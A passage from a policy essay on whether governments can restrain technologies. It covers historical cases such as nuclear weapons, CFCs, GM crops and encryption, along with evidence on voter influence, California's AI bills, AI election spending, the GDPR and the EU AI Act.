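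After that the United States aimed only to limit the number of countries with the bomb. In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless these efforts succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s.

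Kennedy was in effect estimating Dahl's missing probability, what would happen if the policy failed. Political control may not explain the whole gap between the 20 nuclear states forecast and the actual 9. Many countries that could have built a bomb may never have much wanted one, so the forecast may have been too high, and no one knows by how much.

The main tools for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons were the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspections, export controls, and American promises to defend allies. Taiwan and South Korea both had nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s and dropped them under heavy pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. But neither the treaty nor American pressure stopped India, Pakistan or North Korea from building them.

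Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, regard nuclear weapons as the real test of whether states can stop a technology, because nothing else serves the same purpose, and they stress that many countries built them. But only nine of nearly two hundred countries have them, and Germany and Japan could have built them long ago. Their best reply would be that American protection substituted for a German or Japanese bomb. That seems right, but governments created that substitute deliberately. The great powers still did not give up their own weapons, and the nine countries together have roughly 12,000 warheads.

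### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

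To cut CFC production worldwide, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned CFCs from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in developing ones. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer members pay for new equipment. World production fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost zero by 2010. Chesterman considers the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

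The threat of regulation helped to produce the substitutes that made CFCs easier to give up. In 1987 there were still no good substitutes for several major uses. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986 as the negotiations became serious. DuPont then had a commercial reason to support the ban, because it could sell the replacements.

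In the 1990s, factories in rich countries nearly stopped making CFCs, while factories in developing countries, which had a later deadline, kept making them, and China's output grew. Comparable firms changed direction only if they faced the early deadline, which comes close to refuting the veto thesis that states can only block things. The comparison is imperfect because poorer countries could less easily afford to switch.

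Enforcement worked partly because nobody can hide a gas that spreads through the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Commission wanted a working approval system for genetically modified crops, but several member states wanted to keep the crops out and held up all new approvals from 1998 to 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the European Union (EU) had caused undue delay. By then the EU had strict labelling rules. Since 2015 it has also let each country ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and seventeen countries and parts of two others quickly used this right.

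In 2019 farmers grew GM crops on about 190 million hectares worldwide but on only about 112,000 hectares in the EU, nearly all in Spain. But European livestock eat a great deal of imported GM soya. European governments therefore had much more control over what farmers planted than over what entered the food chain. They had little influence on the technology's development elsewhere, and some of the development work left Europe. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because so many Europeans rejected the crops.

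Public distrust could explain much of this without any law. Mad cow disease had damaged confidence in food regulators, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. Europeans grow only one GM crop, a maize that resists an insect, and farmers have little reason to buy it where that insect is rare. Still, the law did stop some planting. French farmers planted about 21,000 hectares of this maize in 2007, and the area fell to zero when France banned it in 2008. The rules may not last for newer methods, as EU negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of them.

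### Strong encryption

As ordinary people began to use strong encryption, the US government still wanted its police and intelligence agencies to be able to read private communications. Its export rules already treated encryption as a weapon, and did so until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In April 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen.

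Few people outside the US government wanted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the police decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could keep the encryption while blocking police access, and the scheme failed soon afterward.

The export rules lasted longer. For years they limited most exported software to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A French researcher with a network of ordinary workstations broke such a key in eight days in 1995. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Foreign companies supplied the stronger encryption that American companies could not export, and a 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the United States allowed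 companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review.

Phil Zimmermann, the best-known target of the controls, was investigated for about three years after his free encryption program spread abroad, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Barnett and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that the government prosecuted developers. They also overstate how quickly the controls failed when they say that they collapsed within five years, since the export limits kept encryption weak in much consumer software for most of the 1990s. The policy also had a lasting, unintended effect on security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could exploit this.

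The policy failed partly because software is easy to copy and partly because online shops and banks needed encryption. The government may also have minded the spread of encryption less than it seemed to, since documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a large secret programme for getting around it by other means.

### Conditions that recur

The table rates the six cases on five conditions that might make restraint easier. Some of the ratings are open to argument.

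| Case | Few producers | Visible facilities | Substitutes | Weak military value | Organised opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Ordinary jets | Mostly | Yes | US project ended |
| Recombinant DNA | At first | Partly | Few | Partly | Some | Short pause, then safety rules |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Allies' protection | No | Yes, with limited influence | Spread limited |
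| CFCs | Yes | Yes | After the rules loomed | Yes | Yes | Almost eliminated |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | Ordinary seed | Yes | Yes | Little cultivation |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | Mostly against the controls | Controls failed |

Weak military value makes a technology easier to restrict because it eases the competition that Dafoe describes. But it cannot be essential, since nuclear weapons have great military value and have still spread slowly. With both nuclear weapons and CFCs, the restricted activity needs large plants or leaves physical traces. Encryption needed no such plants and left no such traces, and anyone with a computer could copy it.

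Six cases can't establish which of the five conditions matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. The attempt to control encryption met none of them and failed, so the lack of any one could explain the failure. The conditions can also change. Governments helped to create the substitutes for CFCs, and the airliner had no organised opposition when Shurcliff began his campaign.

### The problem of choosing cases

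Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need much more analysis. A long list is useful because anyone can pick a few cases to support a favoured conclusion. In a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because the weapons that exist are better known than those nobody built. His examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even though a treaty to ban it had failed, and mechanised sawmills in England, which people avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

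The sawmill case does not fit the theory of state capacity well, since a nonexistent law seems to have worked better than many real ones. Other entries on the list are less convincing. Maas suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time were also a good reason, and abandoning a technology because it works badly is not evidence of restraint.

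AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a narrower list than its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The project looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated geoengineering (altering the climate to counteract global warming), nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It lists CFCs, GM crops and nuclear weapons as plausible cases that it has not examined.

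AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. It attributes restraint largely to social norms, often combined with regulation, and notes that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful. It also describes how limits on using a technology can slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, but around 1970 opposition and regulation began to reduce construction, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn.

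AI Impacts says the biggest weakness of its cases is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. A company that tested its Covid vaccine a month sooner by infecting volunteers might have saved thousands of lives without selling many more doses. It may therefore not have been very tempted to run such a trial, even though the public lost a great deal without one.

The founders of Mechanize list failures instead, including Catholic monarchs' failure to control the printing press and Britain's failure to stop smugglers from taking designs for industrial machinery abroad. These are good examples, but the founders chose them because the controls had failed, just as Maas chose his because somebody held back, so neither list can show how often restraint succeeds. A hundred successes would be an impressive record if governments had seriously tried to restrain 200 technologies, but a poor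 one if they had tried to restrain 5,000. A fair test would start with a list of attempts that somebody drew up without knowing the outcomes.

It is also hard to say when a delay counts as control. The supersonic ban gave people under the likely flight paths decades of quieter skies, and for some of them it lasted the rest of their lives. Believers in inevitability can still call it a mere delay once it ends. A delay is more useful if people spend it making the technology safer, as engineers seem to have done with sonic booms. Those who dismiss delays have a point when the same product arrives later with the same dangers.

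### Frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI has few producers. Barnett points out that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. He adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so the supply could stay concentrated for some time. But the developers are in rival countries, and the American and Chinese governments would each have to believe that the other was holding its companies back.

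Outsiders can see the facilities but not what happens inside them. AI Impacts observes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Governments may also have chips in military buildings that they would never open to a rival's inspectors. Barnett suggests that if all monitoring failed, countries could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, though this would also mean giving up the chips' economic benefits.

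Whether substitutes exist depends on what a government forbids. Barnett and colleagues argue that nothing can replace AI systems able to do entire jobs, which is plausible if a country gives up all AI. Peter Barnett's plan, however, would let people keep running existing models, which could substitute for forbidden new ones. An older model may be good enough for answering customers' letters, but probably not for an air force that expects its enemy to have a better one. Frontier AI clearly fails the condition of weak military value.

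AI has organised opponents, but they have a harder task than Shurcliff had. Congress had to vote new money for the supersonic airliner every year, and its opponents only had to win one of those votes. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress can't end it by cutting its funding. Opponents need to get a new law through both chambers, and the companies only need to block it. In the *Verfassungsblog* essay, Maas himself warns that several features that helped in his cases are weak or missing in AI, including a long period of development without profitable products.

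These conditions favour narrow restrictions over a general halt. According to Chesterman's review of Maas's book, Maas doubts the value of banning AI techniques, since the same technique can have harmless uses, and would rather focus on what AI systems can do. The idea of keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons has begun to attract support. Such a rule would restrict one use without changing the general course of AI development.

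AI Impacts also raises a difficulty that none of the five conditions covers. The risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so even partial limits reduced them. Two nuclear power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, and fewer aircraft make less noise. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, governments would need a much better record than they have with nuclear weapons, where having nine nuclear-armed countries instead of twenty counts as a success.

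## Whether voters' wishes reach technology policy

William Shurcliff's campaign against the supersonic airliner helped change technology policy, but one victory cannot show how often governments do what the public wants. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans told pollsters with what the federal government did afterwards, and concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence.

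### 1,779 proposed policies

Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a possible policy change, such as a bigger defence budget or cuts to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. For each question he estimated what share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles favoured the change. He called people at the 90th percentile the affluent. He then checked whether the government made the change within four years, and worked out where 43 prominent interest groups stood on it.

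He and Page estimated an equation of this form:

Adoption = a + b₁ × median citizens + b₂ × affluent citizens + b₃ × interest groups + error

Each coefficient b measures how much the chance of adoption rises with one group's support when the other two groups' support stays the same. On its own, the support of median citizens predicted adoption quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. With all three groups in the equation, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page inferred that ordinary people often got what they wanted, but only because richer people wanted it too.

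They also found that most proposals fail. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and only about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured. It is therefore not unusual that a popular AI proposal has not become law.

### The dispute over the statistics

Bashir (2015) objected that the method was unreliable because median and affluent citizens want such similar things. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, and in about a fifth of his data sets the method still found that they had almost no influence. Gilens replied, more convincingly, that Bashir had kept only about 5 per cent of the data sets he generated, and that his filter favoured those in which average citizens seemed to have little influence. When Gilens removed the filter and another step that shrank the coefficients, the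 false result appeared less than 1 per cent of the time.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a more serious problem with a second test that Gilens had used, which kept only policies where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Some of these policies are more popular with the rich and others with the poor, and the government adopts more of those the rich prefer. Some invented figures show why mixing the two sets is misleading.

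| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 40% |

Within each set, more support among the poor is associated with a higher chance of adoption. This association disappears when the four rows are pooled, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The average chance of adoption is then 40 per cent at every level of support, which may lead readers to conclude that the wishes of the poor make no difference.

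Enns simulated a country in which rich and poor had equal influence. In this simulation, Gilens's test gave the poor a coefficient of −0.01 and the affluent 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens reported for the real United States. When Enns allowed for the difference between the two sets in the real data, the figures became 0.33 and 0.31.

That does not prove equal influence either. Enns also simulated a country in which only the affluent counted, and the corrected test still estimated the poor's influence at 0.31. The wishes of median and affluent Americans correlate at 0.94, which leaves too little disagreement to tell whom politicians are following. He adds that the three-group equation depends on an uncertain correction for survey error. In an earlier article, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he argued that the middle class can get much of what it wants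 even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Gilens and Page reasonably call that democracy by coincidence, because people who get what they want only when the affluent agree with them have no control.

The affluent people in these data are also not very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers earn in Bakersfield, California. The data contain nothing about billionaires, who probably have more influence on technology policy.

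In a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had really changed, since policies still pass more often when the affluent like them better than other people do. Enns answered that this pattern also holds for policies that most affluent people oppose, so it is not clearly an advantage for them.

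For AI, the most relevant of Enns's calculations compares the whole public with organised groups. Public support had a coefficient of 3.11, business groups 2.37 and mass-membership groups 1.11, and the difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. These figures are associations, and politicians may have shaped some of the opinions they seemed to follow. The data also leave out proposals that pollsters never asked about, including any that the structural power of business kept off the agenda. The statistics no longer support the claim that ordinary voters have no influence, but nobody has yet measured how much they have.

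### What people want from AI policy

In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The gap between the parties is small for a political issue. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI's development, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent of all respondents and 79 per cent of Republicans chose to keep the rules.

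People who want rules do not necessarily trust the government to write them. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58 per cent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried that it would go too far. But 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, so a politician could cite the survey as a reason either to regulate AI or to do nothing.

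British opinion is similar on the main point. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

All these questions understate what people might have to give up for safety. Gallup mentioned slower development, but not higher prices, lost jobs or a Chinese lead, and respondents would probably have been less united if it had. CBS News found earlier in 2026 that people feared what a local data centre would do to the environment, though more of them expected it to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. A campaign can get quite different answers by choosing which of these effects to mention.

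### California's SB 1047

The clearest example of this is California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued them for catastrophic harm.

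In late August the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Seventy per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, also polled on it, but its question described a new state agency and small startups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". With that wording, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

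The Chamber's description was less accurate than the institute's. Legislators removed the new agency from the bill, and few small startups spend $100 million on training a model. But the institute's question left out the costs. Most respondents had probably heard little about SB 1047 before the interview, so they were reacting to a sentence or two from an interested party. Support for testing in general was much more solid than support for this bill.

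The state senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed the final version by about three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether models were used in high-risk settings. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Other critics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, feared that it would discourage open-weight models. Several of California's Democratic members of Congress had also asked him to veto it.

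Wiener replied that the veto left the companies building the most powerful models without binding rules. The size threshold was meant to spare small firms, and the danger of small models is a reason to add rules for them, not to drop the rules for large ones. Newsom also weakened his objection to the threshold a year later by signing SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but omits the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the liability for catastrophic harm. An expert report he had by then may have changed his mind, but the obligations seem to have troubled him more than the threshold did.

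In his veto message, Newsom mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. That fits the theory that governments give way to firms whose investment they need, though a governor could also mention it out of pride. Public opinion did reach the legislature, but the governor alone then stopped the bill. Overriding his veto would have taken 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, more than the bill had received there.

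### Lobbyists and election committees

Companies must report what they spend lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported over $24 million, but that covers all its lobbying, and the law does not require companies to say how much they spent lobbying on AI.

The sums in the 2026 congressional elections were far larger. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI money funded much of the two main networks. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures.

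| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| On Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen helped fund Leading the Future. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed Federal Election Commission records and found that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used for elections.

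Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is not evidence of influence. Bores, who had written New York's AI law as a member of the state assembly, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. His supporters outspent the industry by almost two to one, which makes it hard to attribute his defeat to industry money. Legislators in other states may nevertheless have noticed that writing an AI law can attract $8 million in hostile advertising, and filings would not show whether any of them quietly dropped a bill as a result.

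Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group says this breaks the disclosure rules.

Both networks spent far less in the general election. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million shortly before the vote. Campaign finance observers told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future says instead that money has more effect in primaries, where voters hardly know the candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which repeats TechCrunch's reporting. Both explanations could be true. The $4.8 million went towards supporting Darline Graham, a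 Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

Individual donors from the industry gave more than either network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. These donors have interests besides AI, so only part of this money counts as an attempt to influence AI policy.

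### What voters decided in November

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 elections. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and in the CBS poll, more than half said that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. Voters can consider several issues major factors, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most crucial one.

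AI ranked well down the list when voters had to choose the country's top issue. Most of the about 80,000 people who answered the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). A separate CBS News analysis (2026) of why the Democrats won cited inflation, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran, and did not mention AI.

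The fact that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic is weak evidence that the issue moved votes, because most Republicans did not want a data centre nearby either and still mainly voted Republican. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned against data centres and won, but Democrats that year were winning in places they had not won for decades. Showing that the issue helped them would require comparing them with similar Democrats who ignored it, which the exit polls don't do.

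Opposing data centres is different from wanting to control frontier AI. CBS found that people who expect AI to do harm are more likely to oppose a local data centre. But a town can also keep one out to protect its water supply and electricity bills, and the company will train the same model somewhere else.

### A Congress facing a veto

Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who wants AI development slowed, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. That looks possible, as several Republicans have backed AI restrictions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Much of the industry had wanted the moratorium.

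Donald Trump's veto is a much greater obstacle. He prefers what he calls "self-policing" by the companies. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if no Democrat defected, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

The Democrats do not agree among themselves either. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with them, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Other proposals would require independent evaluations, incident reports or a means of switching a system off. AP reported in December that lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should replace state laws. This could decide whether a new federal law strengthens or weakens control, because a mild one that replaced stricter state laws might suit the industry well.

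Wiblin suggests several ways around the veto. Congress could start with measures that both parties like, such as protection for whistleblowers and tighter controls on chip exports. It could also put AI provisions into bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. The second approach is risky, since a president may veto the bill anyway. Trump did so in December 2020, partly because the bill did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Both chambers overrode him within ten days, but that bill had passed with huge majorities, and a disputed AI clause could lose some of those votes.

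The Senate can also reject the president's nominees for posts that deal with AI. Committees in either chamber don't need the president's signature to demand documents or make company staff testify under oath. They can use hearings to bring out safety tests that a company chose not to publish, but they can't use them to order the company to stop training a model.

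## Measured effects of binding rules and voluntary pledges

Even a law passed over a veto would still have to change what companies do in the way legislators wanted. The best evidence on this comes from an older digital law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since 25 May 2018. It covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

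### Apps after the GDPR

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. New apps also became rarer. The researchers estimated that the natural logarithm of the number of new apps fell by 0.639, which is a drop of 47 per cent:

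e^(−0.639) − 1 = −0.472

It is harder to show that the GDPR caused all this. The researchers could not choose who came under the law, so their study is a quasi-experiment that relies on the law's timing. They could not find similar apps outside the law's reach to use as a comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps made in the EU disappeared, as did 38 to 50 per cent of apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Either developers around the world were reacting to a European law, or something else was removing apps everywhere.

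Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suspected that the decline came from Google itself, which had begun clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store. Apple's store, subject to the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps. Google's decline also began two months before the law took effect, when more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have withdrawn their apps on the same day. The Oxford researchers also attributed the decline to a new rule that apps must support recent versions of Android. This explanation is less convincing, because Google's announcement of the rule exempted existing apps that their developers had stopped updating.

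The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. The law therefore probably caused much of the fall in new apps, though some of that fall came before May 2018 and may reflect a crowded market. It is much less certain how much the law contributed to existing apps leaving.

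The gain in privacy was small. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, fell from about 50 per cent before the law to about 44 per cent after it. But the share had already been falling, and the estimated effect is only 2.3 percentage points once that trend is removed. The apps that left had only about 3 per cent of the market, so their departure protected or harmed few users.

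The apps that developers never launched may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, and the researchers calculate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps. They assume that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the others and that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps. Permissions are a narrow measure of privacy. An app may ask for the same data as before but store it more carefully, and the law also gave people the right to see and delete what companies hold about them.

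### Fewer suppliers with larger shares

Most websites load code from outside suppliers that place advertisements or count visitors, and many of these suppliers collect data about visitors. In a study published in 2023, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, the sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, but the market had become 17 per cent more concentrated.

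Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A made-up example shows how use can fall while concentration rises. Suppose websites load a large supplier 50 times, a medium one 30 times and a small one 20 times, so H is 0.38. After the law, those counts fall to 48, 24 and 13. Total use has fallen by 15 per cent, but H has risen to 0.42 because the large supplier lost least.

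Websites dropped small suppliers more readily than those owned by Google and Facebook, perhaps because they expected a large company to have better lawyers. Both the drop in suppliers and the shift toward Google and Facebook had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

For a few months, the GDPR did what legislators wanted by reducing the number of companies that could track people across the web. It also increased the market share of two companies whose hold on personal data had already worried European politicians. That gain does not by itself show regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, because a company can benefit from a rule it did not ask for. In Dahl's terms, the GDPR had a large effect on conduct but did much less to achieve the purpose for which legislators passed it.

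### What the EU requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

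A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must have a safety framework that explains how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. They must send each update to the framework to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the Act, but they cannot use the parts of the code they did not sign as a convenient way to prove it.

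The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

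By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. The first large fine under the GDPR, €50 million against Google, came eight months after that law took effect. By April 2022, according to Janßen and colleagues, European regulators had imposed 1,054 GDPR fines worth more than €1.6 billion.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't apply to the duties on general-purpose models, but it may weaken them, since companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare.

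Some evidence suggests that the law changed companies' conduct before anyone could enforce it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The threat of enforcement may have been enough, as in Dahl's example of a professor who got students to read a book by threatening to fail them and never had to do it. But the companies were also responding to one another and to more capable models, so the timing suggests but does not prove that the law caused the change.

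The French company Mistral came last in the same index, but its rank is not evidence that European regulation achieves little. The AI Act covers companies that sell in Europe wherever they are based, so Mistral, OpenAI and Google all have to obey it. As with the GDPR, there is no clear group of unregulated companies for comparison.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. By comparison, the largest EU fine for a company with $20 billion in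 revenue would be $600 million.

In a passage of SB 53 that *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, the legislature justified the law by saying that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore required little new of the leading companies, and its first effects should appear among those that had lagged behind.

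*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report requested by Governor Newsom, recommended a policy of "trust but verify". It favoured more disclosure by companies, as well as protection for whistleblowers, reports of harm after release, and outside evaluations. SB 53 contains most of this but doesn't require independent audits. *Position* (2026) points out that the state accepts a developer's own account of its risks, so a company can obey the law even if no one has verified its safety claims.

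Models that a company uses internally before releasing them are especially hard for outsiders to judge. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers describe what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. The paper expresses hope that SB 53, New York's law and the EU code will provide a basis for such reports, but acknowledges that companies may treat any published standard as the most they need to do.

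New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027, so New York had little to enforce in 2026. In 2025, legislators in Illinois and New York were also considering requiring annual outside audits, according to Bommasani and colleagues. That requirement would go beyond SB 53 in the area where SB 53 is weakest.

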